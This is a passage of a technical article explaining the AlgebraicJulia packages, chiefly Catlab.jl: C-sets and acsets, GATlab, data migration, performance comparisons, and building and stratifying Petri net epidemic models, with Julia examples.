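# AlgebraicJulia and Catlab.jl: category theory software for building scientific models from parts

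## What AlgebraicJulia is and the mathematics it uses

AlgebraicJulia is a family of open-source packages for building, combining and simulating scientific models in Julia, a programming language for numerical and scientific work. The packages use methods from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Catlab.jl is the general library, and specialised packages for epidemics, dynamical systems and physics build on it.

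### The problem: models buried in code

A scientific model usually reaches other scientists as a simulation program. The program may compute the right numbers, but much of what its author knew about the model is missing from the code or appears only in comments and variable names. *A Compositional Framework for Scientific Model Augmentation* (Halter, Herlihy and Fairbanks, 2019) gives three examples of such knowledge. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Metres cannot be added to metres per second. A signal over time needs different treatment from a signal over frequency, although a program stores both as arrays of floating-point numbers.

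Halter and colleagues' main case was the SIR model, the standard simple model of an epidemic, in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. It takes three starting values, one for each group, and two parameters, an infection rate and a recovery rate. In the program they analysed, the list of starting values and the list of parameters had the same Julia type, so Julia's type checks could not distinguish them. Changing a program like this is also laborious. Another of their scripts simulates individuals who fall ill, recover and lose their immunity. It has no state for death, so a scientist who wants to study a fatal disease has to add that state and its transitions to the code by hand.

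SemanticModels.jl, a tool from 2019, was designed to recover the structure of a model from its program. It inserted recording statements into the code, ran it, and built a graph with types as nodes and functions as edges. Its developers thought this would serve scientists better than having them rewrite their work in a special-purpose language. A year later, the approach had largely reversed. In *Compositional Scientific Computing with Catlab and Semantic Models* (Halter, Patterson and colleagues, 2020), the scientist builds the model as a data structure from the start, and the software generates the simulation from it.

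AlgebraicJulia has kept to that design. An old simulation stays outside the system until somebody restates it in the library's terms, but other programs can then inspect, compare and change the model without interpreting simulation code. The Topos Institute in Berkeley, California, a research institute where several of the developers work, calls such models "declarative". Its *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) contrasts them with "analysis recipes", in which the assumptions stay implicit.

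### Categories, functors and natural transformations

A category consists of objects and arrows (also called morphisms) between them. If one arrow ends at the object where another starts, the two compose into a single arrow. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. For instance, the category **Set** has all sets as its objects and all functions between them as its arrows.

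**Set** is enormous, but the categories that a modeller writes down in Catlab are usually tiny. The running example here, **Gr**, has two objects, E and V, and two parallel arrows between them:

`src, tgt : E → V`

Together with the two identities, `src` and `tgt` make four arrows. Composing them produces no new arrows, since `src` and `tgt` both end at V and the only arrow that starts at V is its identity.

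A functor is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves composition and identities. A functor from **Gr** to **Set** therefore picks out a set of edges, a set of vertices, and two functions that give each edge a source and a target. In other words, it is a directed graph. Patterson (2020), in *Graphs and C-sets I*, builds one with three vertices and four edges:

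| Edge | src | tgt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

Edges 2 and 3 run between the same two vertices, and edge 4 is a loop. A simple graph allows neither, because each of its edges is just a pair of distinct vertices. Here the edges form their own set, so two edges can share both endpoints.

The rule about preserving composition adds no constraint in **Gr**, but it matters once the small category contains equations. For example, we can add an arrow `inv : E → E` and require that `inv` followed by `src` equals `tgt`, that `inv` followed by `tgt` equals `src`, and that `inv` applied twice is the identity. Any functor to **Set** must then satisfy these equations, so every edge has a partner running the other way, and the result is an undirected graph. Patterson's example of a square has four vertices and eight directed edges, two for each side.

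A schema is a small category that lists the kinds of parts in a structure, the references between them and the rules they obey. A C-set is a functor from a schema C to **Set**. Catlab's main data structure, the acset, is a C-set whose parts can also carry data such as numbers or text.

Maps between functors are called natural transformations. Given two functors F and G from a category C to a category D, a natural transformation α from F to G consists of an arrow α_c : F(c) → G(c) for every object c of C. For every arrow f : c → d in C, F(f) followed by α_d must equal α_c followed by G(f).

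For graphs, a natural transformation consists of a function on edges and a function on vertices. AlgebraicJulia's *Lecture 7* shows that the naturality condition requires these functions to preserve sources and targets. For example, let H be a second graph with two vertices, a and b, an edge p from a to b, and a loop q at b. We can map vertex 1 of the graph in the table to a, vertices 2 and 3 to b, edge 1 to p, and the other three edges to q. This preserves every source and target, so it is a natural transformation. Mapping vertices 1 and 2 both to a would fail, because edge 1 would then have to map to an edge from a to a, and H has none.

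This kind of map is called a graph homomorphism, and the concept is much older than Catlab. Nothing in the definition is specific to graphs, and AlgebraicJulia's *Graphs and C-sets III* (2021) uses it for the homomorphisms of every C-set. A programmer can therefore write one homomorphism search and run it on graphs, Petri nets (networks of species and the transitions that convert them) or a newly invented kind of C-set.

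In Catlab, categories mostly describe the subject matter and imply nothing about the host language. Patterson (2022), in *Principles and pitfalls of software design for applied category theory*, distinguishes this from using category theory to design programs, which readers may know from Haskell. He also warns mathematicians not to expect their definitions to turn into code line by line. A computer can store a function out of a finite set as a list of values, but a function between arbitrary sets has to be a rule. Catlab therefore has no single construct that corresponds to **Set**, and someone has to choose a representation for each case.

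### Who built it, and with whose money

Evan Patterson started Catlab in 2017 as a computer algebra system for applied category theory, and James Fairbanks started SemanticModels.jl in 2018. According to Lynch and Fairbanks's *Computational Category Theory in Applied Mathematics*, Patterson and Fairbanks began to collaborate in 2019 and set up the AlgebraicJulia organisation to maintain their packages. Patterson was then at Stanford University and Fairbanks at the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Patterson later moved to the Topos Institute and Fairbanks to the University of Florida, which became the project's two main homes. In 2022, Patterson listed the other core contributors as Andrew Baas, Sophie Libkind, Owen Lynch, Kris Brown and Micah Halter.

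Much of the money came from the US military's research agencies. Lynch and Fairbanks list funders and collaborators together by field. They list DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, under epidemiology, physics simulation and task planning. DARPA's ASKEM programme, on automating the extraction and modelling of scientific knowledge, covers two of those fields. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research gave Patterson a young investigator's award for work on statistical models. They also list Carnegie Mellon University, the US standards institute NIST and the oil company Chevron under industrial processes and data management, the University of Saskatchewan under epidemiology, and Mozilla under education.

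Catlab depends heavily on Patterson, who made 1,870 of its 2,601 commits (recorded changes to the code), or about 72%, according to an undated count by the software index Ecosyste.ms. The work was somewhat more spread out in the last year of that count, when 11 people made 100 commits.

### Generalized algebraic theories and GATlab

Patterson's computer algebra system needed a way to tell a computer what a category is, and what a group or a ring is too. Catlab uses generalized algebraic theories, or GATs, which John Cartmell introduced in his doctoral thesis. A GAT lists types, operations and equations. What separates it from an ordinary algebraic theory is that a type may depend on values. The theory of categories shows why that helps:

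| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ob is a type | There are objects |
| Hom(a, b) is a type, for a and b in Ob | Any two objects have a type of arrows from one to the other |
| id(a) is in Hom(a, a) | Every object has an identity arrow |
| f · g is in Hom(a, c), for f in Hom(a, b) and g in Hom(b, c) | Arrows that meet end to end compose |
| (f · g) · h = f · (g · h) | Composition is associative |
| id(a) · f = f | An identity on the left changes nothing |
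| f · id(b) = f | An identity on the right changes nothing |

The type Hom(a, b) depends on the objects a and b. Composition takes f of type Hom(a, b) and g of type Hom(b, c), so f must end at the object where g begins. Without dependent types, composition would have to be undefined for some pairs of morphisms.

GATlab.jl now handles these theories. *GATlab* (Lynch, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of more than 90 of them and two ways to use a theory. In a symbolic model, the operations only build expressions. Composing the symbols f and g yields the expression f · g, which the software can simplify, for instance by treating (f · g) · h and f · (g · h) as the same. In a computational model, a programmer supplies ordinary Julia code for each operation. Catlab can use the two together by turning a diagram of connected processes into a symbolic expression and then evaluating that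 expression with a computational model.

Finite sets make a good computational model. A program can represent the set {1, …, n} by the object n and store a function as its list of values. For example, [1, 2, 2] is a function from a three-element set to a two-element set. To compose it with [2, 1], which swaps the two elements, the program looks up each value of the first list in the second and gets [2, 1, 1]. The identity on 2 is the list [1, 2].

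Matrices also form a category with whole numbers as objects, and there the identity on 2 is the two-by-two identity matrix. This caused trouble in older versions of Catlab because Julia decides which code to run from the types of the arguments, and a call such as `id(2)` contains only an integer, which fits both categories. Catlab worked around this by wrapping the integers in specially made types. Brown (2025) explains in *Catlab Refactor I* that the developers then had to pack an unwieldy amount of information into those types. In GATlab the programmer passes the intended model along with the call, so the same integer can be an object in any number of categories.

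GATlab also has maps between theories. For example, the theory of monoids describes a set with an associative operation and a unit. One map interprets the operation as addition and the unit as 0, and another interprets them as multiplication and 1. Given a working implementation of arithmetic, GATlab derives either monoid without further code. A map that paired addition with the unit 1 would be wrong because it would require 1 + x = x.

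The software checks only some of this mathematics. GATlab verifies that a programmer has supplied code for every operation in a theory, but not that the code satisfies the theory's equations. Lynch and colleagues mention random testing of the equations as future work. Checking a general map between theories can require proofs that no algorithm is guaranteed to settle. The software can derive the definition of a functor from the GAT of categories, but not that of a natural transformation. For that, Lynch and colleagues point to a richer formalism, the "cartesian double theories" of Michael Lambert and Patterson. According to Catlab's README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the package is neither a theorem prover nor a proof assistant, and formal verification is outside the project's scope.

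GATlab replaced Catlab's old core in October 2023 (Lynch 2023, *GATlab Is Now The Core of Catlab*), and the change shipped in version 0.16. Version 0.17, released in 2025, broke a good deal of existing code. Users working with acsets now had to specify the category, which Catlab had previously inferred. The release notes on Ecosyste.ms also list some losses, including a method of finding homomorphisms that had not yet been rewritten and slower code when the convenient new notation is used inside a computationally heavy loop.

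The stricter rules exposed an old logic error when the developers updated AlgebraicPetri.jl, the package for Petri nets. A function that merged pairs of labels into single labels had left a map attached to the model unchanged, so the map still required pairs. This is one bug in one package, but Halter and colleagues had complained about this kind of mismatch in 2019.

### Which package to install

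Most newcomers should start with the package for their kind of model. The table is based on the lists by Lynch and Fairbanks and on Topos Institute's *Software* page.

| Purpose | Package |
|---|---|
| General category theory: C-sets, wiring diagrams, gluing structures together | Catlab.jl |
| Defining new algebraic theories and implementing them | GATlab.jl |
| Petri nets, including epidemic and reaction models | AlgebraicPetri.jl |
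| Stock and flow diagrams | StockFlow.jl |
| Dynamical systems made of connected parts | AlgebraicDynamics.jl |
| Rules that rewrite a structure step by step | AlgebraicRewriting.jl |
| Agent-based models | AlgebraicABMs.jl |
| Physics equations over space, such as heat and fluid flow | Decapodes.jl |
| The meshes on which those equations run | CombinatorialSpaces.jl |
| Connections to databases | AlgebraicRelations.jl |
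| Drawing diagrams in a graphical editor | Semagrams.jl |

The AlgebraicJulia project describes Catlab on its home page as close to version 1.0, and warns that the interfaces of AlgebraicPetri, AlgebraicDynamics, CombinatorialSpaces and Decapodes may still change substantially. Catlab's may too, given how much changed in version 0.17, so it is sensible for anyone who builds on these packages to record the exact versions.

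Catlab version 0.17.5, a maintenance release, came out on 23 March 2026. *AlgebraicJulia/Catlab.jl* (Patterson, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) lists three merged changes. Two concern compatibility with a package for printing tables, and Copilot, GitHub's AI coding agent, wrote one of them. The third restored an earlier change that had been lost. Good First Issue's *AlgebraicJulia repositories* shows a later commit on 12 May 2026.

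In June, Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) announced that CatColab, the institute's web-based modelling environment, could call Catlab through a new Julia service. So far only one proof-of-concept analysis uses the service, and the institute plans to run agent-based models and physics simulations through it.

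## Storing a model as an attributed C-set

A road map is a directed graph with two coordinates for every junction and a length for every road. The length can exceed the straight-line distance because of bends and hills. A C-set can store the junctions and roads, but not their coordinates and lengths. *Categorical Data Structures for Technical Computing* (Patterson, Lynch and Fairbanks, 2021) uses this example to introduce attributed C-sets, or acsets.

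An acset is an ordinary Julia value that works like a small relational database in memory. It can link a table of roads to a table of junctions, which a data frame has no built-in way to do because it is a single table. A relational database also has such links, but it is usually a large separate system with its own query language, so running one for each of a million small graphs would be impractical.

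### From the schema to the filled tables

The first step is to write down the schema and generate a data type from it:

```julia
using Catlab

@present SchRoadMap(FreeSchema) begin
  (V, E)::Ob               # tables: junctions and roads
  (src, tgt)::Hom(E, V)    # each road refers to two junctions
  T::AttrType              # a type of data, still open
  (x, y)::Attr(V, T)       # coordinates of a junction
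  length::Attr(E, T)       # length of a road
end

@acset_type RoadMap(SchRoadMap, index=[:src, :tgt])
```

The next step is to choose floating-point numbers for `T` and add the parts. `add_part!` returns the row number of the new part, and roads refer to their junctions by row number.

```julia
roads = RoadMap{Float64}()
a = add_part!(roads, :V, x=0.0, y=0.0)
b = add_part!(roads, :V, x=3.0, y=4.0)
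c = add_part!(roads, :V, x=3.0, y=10.0)
add_part!(roads, :E, src=a, tgt=b, length=5.0)
add_part!(roads, :E, src=b, tgt=c, length=6.0)
```

The acset now consists of two tables:

| V | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |

| E | src | tgt | length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Queries can follow the references in either direction:

```julia
roads[2, :length]           # 6.0
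roads[2, [:src, :y]]        # 4.0, the y-coordinate where road 2 starts
incident(roads, 2, :src)    # [2], the roads that leave junction 2
```

The last query follows `src` backwards, from a junction to its outgoing roads. Because the type has an index on `src`, Catlab keeps a list of these roads for every junction and looks it up in constant time. Without the index, it would have to scan the whole column. According to AlgebraicJulia's *Library Reference* for ACSets.jl, an index also makes removing junctions faster but removing roads slightly slower, since the lists need updating.

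Calling `rem_part!(roads, :V, 1)` deletes the junction at (0,0) and moves the last junction into the free row, so the junction at (3,10) becomes number 1. Catlab updates road 2 to use the new number. Road 1 stays in its table with a source of 0, which means "undefined". Calling `cascading_rem_part!` instead would delete road 1 too.

A generic library like this could easily be slow, because every operation would have to look up the schema first. Catlab avoids this with a Julia feature called generated functions. The type `RoadMap{Float64}` contains a full description of the schema. When a program first calls an operation on that type, Julia generates code for that schema and reuses it in later calls. If the schema is large compared with the data, generating the code may take more time than it saves. For that case, the Catlab manual's chapter *Categorical algebra* recommends "dynamic" acsets,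 which keep the schema as an ordinary value and generate no code, but much of the higher-level functionality does not yet accept them.

The same steps work for an epidemic model. A Petri net needs one table each for species, transitions, inputs and outputs. Every input or output refers to one species and one transition. In the SIR model, the species are the three groups of people and the transitions are infection and recovery. A modeller can store the starting values as an attribute of the species and the rates as an attribute of the transitions. The two lists that Julia could not distinguish in Halter and colleagues' program are then columns of different tables.

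The small package ACSets.jl stores acsets and writes them and their schemas to files. Catlab and other packages that build on it provide the mathematical operations, such as homomorphism search and data migration.

### Combinatorial data, attribute data and the exact definition

The tables above contain two kinds of numbers. We can renumber the junctions, and as long as we update `src` and `tgt` to match, we still have the same road map. But if we change the length 6 to 2, we have a different map. Patterson and colleagues call the junction numbers combinatorial data and the lengths attribute data. Combinatorial data only records how parts relate to each other, while attribute data has a meaning outside the acset.

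The definition of a schema separates tables from attribute types. Let **2** be the category with two objects, 0 and 1, and one non-identity arrow, from 0 to 1. A schema is a small category |S| with a functor S : |S| → **2**. S₀, the part of |S| that S sends to 0, contains the tables and the references between them. S₁, the part that S sends to 1, contains the attribute types and has no arrows except identities. The attributes are the arrows from S₀ to S₁. No arrows go from S₁ to S₀, because **2** has none from 1 to 0.

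Next we choose a functor K : S₁ → **Set**, which gives every attribute type its set of possible values. An acset on S with typing K is a functor

`G : |S| → Set`, with `G = K` on S₁.

For the road map, S₀ is the category **Gr** from the first section, S₁ contains only T, and K(T) is the set of real numbers, which the computer approximates with floating-point numbers. The functor G sends V to {1, 2, 3}, E to {1, 2}, and `length` to the function with values 5 and 6. Since G preserves composition, it also determines composite attributes such as `src` followed by `x`, the x-coordinate of a road's starting point. Catlab does not need to store these. *The categorical scoop on attributed C-sets* (Lynch, 2020) notes that it only stores columns for the arrows that the schema lists.

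A homomorphism of acsets is a natural transformation that is the identity on S₁. It sends junctions to junctions and roads to roads without changing any attribute. For example, if a second road map has a single road of length 5 from (0,0) to (3,4), there is exactly one homomorphism from it to our road map. If we move the road's starting point to (1,0), there is none.

### What the slice-category theorem gives

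Patterson and colleagues prove that acsets on a given schema and typing are equivalent to something category theorists already understood well. For any C-set D, the slice category over D has as its objects the C-sets F together with a homomorphism F → D. Its arrows are the homomorphisms between these C-sets that are compatible with the maps to D. The theorem states that there is a D for which

`Acset(S, K) ≅ Set^S₀ / D`.

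For the road map, D is an infinite graph with a vertex for every point in the plane and, between any two points, an edge for every real number. A homomorphism from an ordinary graph to D assigns a point to every junction and a number to every road, which is what the attributes do. Software could not construct this D and does not need to. The theorem matters for what it implies about acsets.

Categories of C-sets have all finite limits and colimits, and so do their slices. Colimits put objects together. They include disjoint unions and pushouts, which glue objects along a shared part. Limits include products and pullbacks, which pair up parts that match. These operations therefore exist for every schema, and standard formulas show how to compute them.

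Colimits are the easier case. The software computes them separately for each table and then fills in the references, so code for colimits of finite sets works for every schema. One basic operation takes two functions f and g from a set A to a set B and merges f(a) with g(a) for every a in A. Applying it to `src` and `tgt` gives the connected pieces of a graph. In our example, road 1 merges junctions 1 and 2, and road 2 merges junctions 2 and 3. This leaves one piece, so the whole map is connected.

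Limits exist too, but they may not be the ones a modeller wants. The product of two plain graphs contains all pairs of vertices and all pairs of edges, so the product of our underlying graph with itself has nine vertices and four edges. In a product of acsets, the projections to the two factors also cannot change coordinates or lengths, so the product can only contain pairs of junctions with the same coordinates and pairs of roads with the same length. The product of our road map with itself is therefore the original map, with three junctions and two roads. A passage in the Catlab manual that seems to predate version 0.17 lists limits of this strict kind as unsupported and recommends more permissive maps.

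### Moving data between schemas

Suppose another program only needs a list of points. Its schema, Points, has one table P with attributes `px` and `py`. We can define a functor f from Points to the road map schema that sends P to V, `px` to `x` and `py` to `y`. The data then moves in the opposite direction from f. Given a road map G, we first apply f and then G, which yields an acset on Points:

`f*(G) = G ∘ f`

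The pullback functor f* is easy to compute because it only copies columns. Here it returns the three points (0,0), (3,4) and (3,10) and discards the roads.

Going from points to road maps is harder, because somebody has to decide which roads there should be. The pullback functor has two adjoints, Σ and Π, which make this decision in opposite ways. For any table of points X and any road map Y, they satisfy

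`Hom(Σ(X), Y) ≅ Hom(X, f*(Y))`

`Hom(f*(Y), X) ≅ Hom(Y, Π(X))`

where Hom(A, B) is the set of homomorphisms from A to B. The first line means that a homomorphism out of Σ(X) must involve no choices beyond where the points go. So Σ(X) has three junctions and no roads. The second line means that once we have decided where the junctions of Y go in Π(X), every road of Y must have exactly one place to go. If roads had no lengths, Π(X) would have one road for each ordered pair of junctions, including a loop at each junction, which makes nine. But homomorphisms preserve lengths, so Π(X) needs a separate road for every pair of junctions and every real number. The result is infinite, even though we started with three points.

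The left adjoint Σ is often more useful. Lynch gives a schema for symmetric graphs in which every edge has a reverse edge with the same attribute. If we use Σ to migrate our one-way roads to a similar schema, we get four roads, two of length 5 and two of length 6. However, Σ can also give infinite results. If a schema requires every junction to have a next junction, as on a bus route, Σ must add a junction after the first, then another after that, and without further equations the sequence never ends.

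Even when the result is finite, it can be hard to compute. Patterson and colleagues note that both adjoints reduce in principle to limits and colimits of sets, but that the reduction can be difficult to work out. The software has to determine which of the newly created parts are equal under the schema's equations.

Since version 0.16, most of the migration code has been in a separate package, DataMigrations.jl. It also supports queries, which build a table of the new schema by combining several tables of the old one. This query finds all routes made of two consecutive roads:

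```julia
@free_diagram SchRoadMap begin
  (r1, r2)::E
  tgt(r1) == src(r2)
end
```

Our map has one such route, from (0,0) to (3,10). A migration can turn these routes into the roads of a new map, using a Julia function to add up the lengths. The result here is a single road of length 11. Optimisation models need similar queries. *JuMP-ing with AlgebraicJulia I* (AlgebraicJulia, 2024) applies Catlab and DataMigrations to a model whose constraints sum over chains of matching entries in three tables.

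Users are responsible for the correctness of the migrations they define. DataMigrations.jl checks that a functor sends arrows to arrows with the right endpoints, but not that it respects the equations of its schema, which is undecidable in general, according to AlgebraicJulia's *Library Reference* for the package. AlgebraicJulia's *Catlab v0.17.1* (2025) also removed a validity check from Σ-migrations.

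We can also keep the schema and change the attribute values. For example, a function from kilometres to miles converts every value of type T. We can also restrict T to a smaller set of values, which deletes all parts with values outside it. If a schema uses one type for different things, this can delete parts we meant to keep. If we restrict T to numbers from 0 to 8 to remove long roads, we lose the junction at (3,10) because its y-coordinate is too large, and road 2 is deleted with it, although its length is only 6. Using a separate type for lengths avoids this.

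### How fast acsets are

Patterson and colleagues compared the speed of acsets with that of two specialised Julia packages, LightGraphs for plain graphs and MetaGraphs for graphs with labels or weights. The tasks included building graphs, looping over their parts, searching them and finding connected components. The results are ratios, and a value below 1 means that acsets were faster.

| Task | Acset time relative to the specialised package |
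|---|---|
| Iterating over edges, directed graph | 0.31 |
| Checking whether an edge exists, directed graph | 0.54 |
| Iterating over neighbours, directed graph | 1.37 |
| Searching a random graph | 1.13 to 1.25 |
| Building a random graph | 1.10 to 1.87 |
| Iterating over neighbours, symmetric graph | 6.19 |
| Building a path, symmetric graph | 9.53 |
| Summing the weights of a weighted graph | 0.001 |

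The results for directed graphs are good for a library with no graph-specific code in its core. The thousandfold advantage in summing weights is less impressive because MetaGraphs attaches a dictionary to every vertex and edge, which is flexible but slow, whereas an acset stores all the weights in one column. The advantage would be smaller over a hand-written type with such a column. Acsets do poorly on symmetric graphs partly because they store each undirected edge as two directed ones.

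All of these are graph tasks, and none measures data migration or homomorphism search, which are the main reasons to choose acsets over a graph library. The figures are also for old software. The paper appeared in *Compositionality* in December 2022 and cites Catlab 0.13.5, from December 2021. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, version 0.15.2 made iteration over neighbours faster and compared two ways of building a path, so at least one of the two worst figures is probably out of date.

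### What a schema cannot express or enforce

A schema can declare that roads have lengths, but it cannot express arithmetic on them. For instance, it cannot require a road to be at least as long as the straight line between its ends or, if roads also had speed limits, define travel time as length divided by speed. Patterson and colleagues deliberately left such operations to ordinary Julia code to keep the data model simple. *Algebraic Databases* (Schultz, Spivak and colleagues, 2016) describes a richer model in which attribute types come with operations and equations.

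A schema can include equations between references, but Catlab does not enforce them when a user edits the data. For example, every road in a symmetric road map should have a reverse, but a user can add a road without one. The manual describes the equations as mostly documentation. Limits and colimits preserve them, so the risk comes from manual edits. Catlab can repair the data with a procedure called the chase, which adds or merges parts until the data satisfies a list of rules. The chase may never finish, so the user has to set a maximum number of rounds.

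Unknown values caused a more practical problem. *Acsets with variables* (Brown and Arlin, 2023) describes a robot that may take any rectangle of rods, tear off the top and fold the rest into a triangle. Storing this rule as ordinary acsets requires giving the rectangle specific side lengths and positions. Homomorphisms preserve attributes, so the rule then applies only to that rectangle.

The solution is to allow variables as attribute values. A homomorphism still has to preserve constants, but it can send a variable to any constant or to another variable. Unlike simple wildcards, variables are distinguishable from each other. To find two consecutive roads of equal length, we build a pattern with variables for all the coordinates and the same variable for both lengths. This pattern has no match in our map, since the road lengths, 5 and 6, differ. If we use two different variables for the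 lengths, it has one match.

Formally, let K₀ be the functor on |S| that agrees with K on the attribute types and makes all the tables empty. In Catlab's version, an acset with variables is a functor F : |S| → **Set** together with an injective natural transformation K₀ → F. Values in the image are constants, and any others are variables. Variables also help with data migration. If we use Σ to turn a plain graph into a road map, the road lengths are unknown, and each can become a variable.

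The extension complicates some operations. If gluing two acsets would force a variable to equal both 5 and 6, Catlab stops with an error. A variable that no part uses could map to any real number, so Catlab can no longer list all homomorphisms. Products also change the attribute types, because the weights of a product are pairs of weights. Brown and Arlin therefore offer the "faux product" as a substitute. It gives each pair of values a new variable, which the user can later replace with a sum, a product or something else.

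### Stating the category in version 0.17

Acsets form several categories, and the product of two road maps can depend on the category. In the strict category, the product of our map with itself has three junctions. In the "loose" category, where homomorphisms may apply a Julia function to the attributes, the product has nine junctions and four roads. Its coordinates and lengths are pairs, such as the length (5, 6) for the road that combines roads 1 and 2.

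Now that users name the category they mean, one Julia type can have several kinds of limits, as Brown explains in *Catlab Refactor III* (2025). A disjoint union of two copies of our map looks like this:

```julia
const Roads = ACSetCategory(ACSetCat(RoadMap{Float64}()))
two_maps = ob(coproduct[Roads](roads, roads))
```

AlgebraicJulia's *Release Notes* list seven categories. Four of them differ in how they treat attributes:

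| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| `CSetCat` | None |
| `ACSetCat` | Homomorphisms preserve them exactly |
| `VarACSetCat` | They may contain variables |
| `LooseACSetCat` | Homomorphisms may change them with a Julia function |

The other three are versions of the first three for acsets that mark parts as deleted instead of renumbering the rest, so a reference from outside the acset stays valid when somebody deletes a different part.

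Before the change, users could choose among several pullback algorithms with a keyword. Now they have to call any algorithm other than the default by name. Catlab also no longer supports some pullbacks in the loose category.

The new rule does not yet apply to homomorphism search or the naturality check, which take the category as an optional argument, `cat`. If the user leaves it out, Catlab chooses one based on the acset without warning. Passing `cat` every time is safer, particularly for acsets with variables or loose maps.

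## Composing a model from parts and running it

The SIR model combines two processes, infection and recovery. In AlgebraicPetri.jl, a modeller can write each process as its own Petri net and use the software to join them. The infection net has the species S and I and one transition, S + I → 2I, in which an infected person infects a susceptible one. The recovery net has the species I and R and the transition I → R. Before they are joined, the two nets have four species between them, because each contains its own I.

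Libkind, Baas and colleagues (2022), in *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling*, build larger epidemic models in this way. In their notation, ours looks like this:

```julia
using Catlab, AlgebraicPetri

infection = Open(LabelledPetriNet([:S, :I], :inf => ((:S, :I) => (:I, :I))))
recovery = Open(LabelledPetriNet([:I, :R], :rec => (:I => :R)))

pattern = @relation (S, I, R) where (S, I, R) begin
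  infection(S, I)
  recovery(I, R)
end

sir = apex(oapply(pattern, Dict(:infection => infection, :recovery => recovery)))
```

### Gluing two nets together

The `@relation` block creates an undirected wiring diagram, which specifies the variables that the components share. Ours has a box for each net, a port for each of the net's species, and three junctions called S, I and R. The two ports for infected people both connect to I, so `oapply` merges them. The diagram is an acset with tables for boxes, ports and junctions. It contains no epidemiology, so we could fill its boxes with other models.

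A net needs a marked boundary before it can connect to anything, and `Open` adds one. Let L be the functor that turns a finite set into a Petri net with those species and no transitions. A structured cospan is a net X with two maps into it:

`L(A) → X ← L(B)`

The sets A and B are the boundaries, and the maps send each of their elements to a species of X. For the infection net, A and B can have one element each, with A's element sent to S and B's to I. The recovery net Y is then a structured cospan from B to another one-element set C, with B's element sent to I and C's to R. `Open` gives every species its own boundary, so a net can have more than two boundaries. According to *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025), Patterson added structured cospans to Catlab in 2020 so that Fairbanks and Halter could implement open Petri nets.

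To compose the two nets, we take the pushout of X ← L(B) → Y. This is a net P with maps from X and Y that agree on L(B). Any other net with two such maps also has exactly one map from P that is compatible with them. In other words, P contains everything in X and Y, and it merges only the parts that both pick from B. For our two nets, the counts are:

| Table | Infection | Recovery | Shared | Composite |
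|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Transitions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Inputs | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Outputs | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

To add deaths, the modeler now writes a third net, I → D, and adds a line for it to the pattern, instead of editing simulation code by hand as in the 2019 script from the first section. The vaccination model of Libkind and colleagues also has three components: an SIR net for unvaccinated people, a similar net for vaccinated people, and a net for vaccination and for infections between the two groups. Gluing these nets together reduces their ten species to five and keeps all seven transitions. Each component can itself be a composite, and the order of composition does not affect the result.

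### From the net to numbers

A Petri net has no equations until we choose an interpretation. The usual choice is the law of mass action, under which a transition happens at a rate equal to its rate constant times the amounts of all its inputs. A species gains from the transitions that produce it and loses from those that consume it. Infection consumes one I and produces two, so it adds one. With infection rate β and recovery rate γ, this gives

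`dS/dt = −βSI`

`dI/dt = βSI − γI`

`dR/dt = γI`

Suppose a town has 990 susceptible and 10 infected people, with β = 0.0003 and γ = 0.1 per day. The model then gives 0.0003 × 990 × 10 = 2.97 infections and 0.1 × 10 = 1 recovery per day, so I grows by 1.97 per day. The simplest way to run the model is Euler's method, which keeps these rates constant during each time step. With a one-day step, it gives S = 987.03, I = 11.97 and R = 1 after one day. A more accurate solver gives I = 12.17, because newly infected people start to infect others during the day.

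The same net can also be used to simulate individual infections and recoveries at random, for example with Gillespie's algorithm. This is useful when only ten people are infected and the outbreak might die out by chance.

### Splitting the population into age groups

Children and adults have different contacts, so a modeller may want separate populations for them. Dividing a model's population this way is called stratification, and Libkind and colleagues do it with a pullback. Given two maps X → Z ← Y, the pullback consists of all pairs of a part of X and a part of Y that map to the same part of Z. Here X is the SIR net, Y is a net that describes the age groups, and Z is a small net of types.

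The type net has one species, "person", and three transitions: an interaction between two people, a change of disease status and a change of group. The maps assign one of these types to every part of the SIR net and the age net:

| Type | SIR net | Age net | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | S, I, R | child, adult | 6 |
| Interaction | infection | child–child, adult–adult, child–adult | 3 |
| Change of disease status | recovery | one for children, one for adults | 2 |
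| Change of group | S → S, I → I, R → R | none | 0 |

The stratified model therefore has six species and five transitions. Each interaction has one input for the susceptible person and one for the infected person. Children can infect adults but not the reverse, because the child is always the infected input in the child–adult interaction. Adding a fourth interaction to the age net allows infection in both directions and gives the stratified model a sixth transition.

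The SIR net now has three extra transitions, such as S → S, which let people move between groups without changing disease state. They have no partners in the age net because children do not become adults in this model. If we stratify by quarantine instead, each of them pairs with entering and with leaving quarantine, which gives six movements. People in quarantine meet no one, so there is only one infection transition. With two recovery transitions, the total is nine.

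Every transition needs a rate. If all age groups can infect each other, n groups need n² infection rates and n recovery rates:

| Groups | Species | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 110 |

The pullback creates the transitions, but the modeller still has to find 110 rates or make assumptions that reduce their number. Assuming everyone recovers at the same rate, for example, only reduces the number to 101.

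Types can also prevent mistakes. In a type net for malaria, people and mosquitoes are different species and only infect each other, so a model with this typing cannot contain a transition that turns a person into a mosquito. But a type net can exclude real mechanisms too. The malaria net excludes transmission from parents to offspring, and the type net for SIR excludes births because each of its transitions has as many outputs as inputs.

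### Petri nets, stock-flow diagrams or general dynamical systems

In a town twice as large, with 1,980 susceptible and 20 infected people, our mass-action model gives 11.88 infections per day, four times as many as before. This implies that everyone in the larger town meets twice as many people. Epidemiologists often avoid this by dividing by the total population N, which a mass-action Petri net cannot do. With a rate of βSI/N and β = 0.3, the small town still has 2.97 infections per day, and the large one has 5.94.

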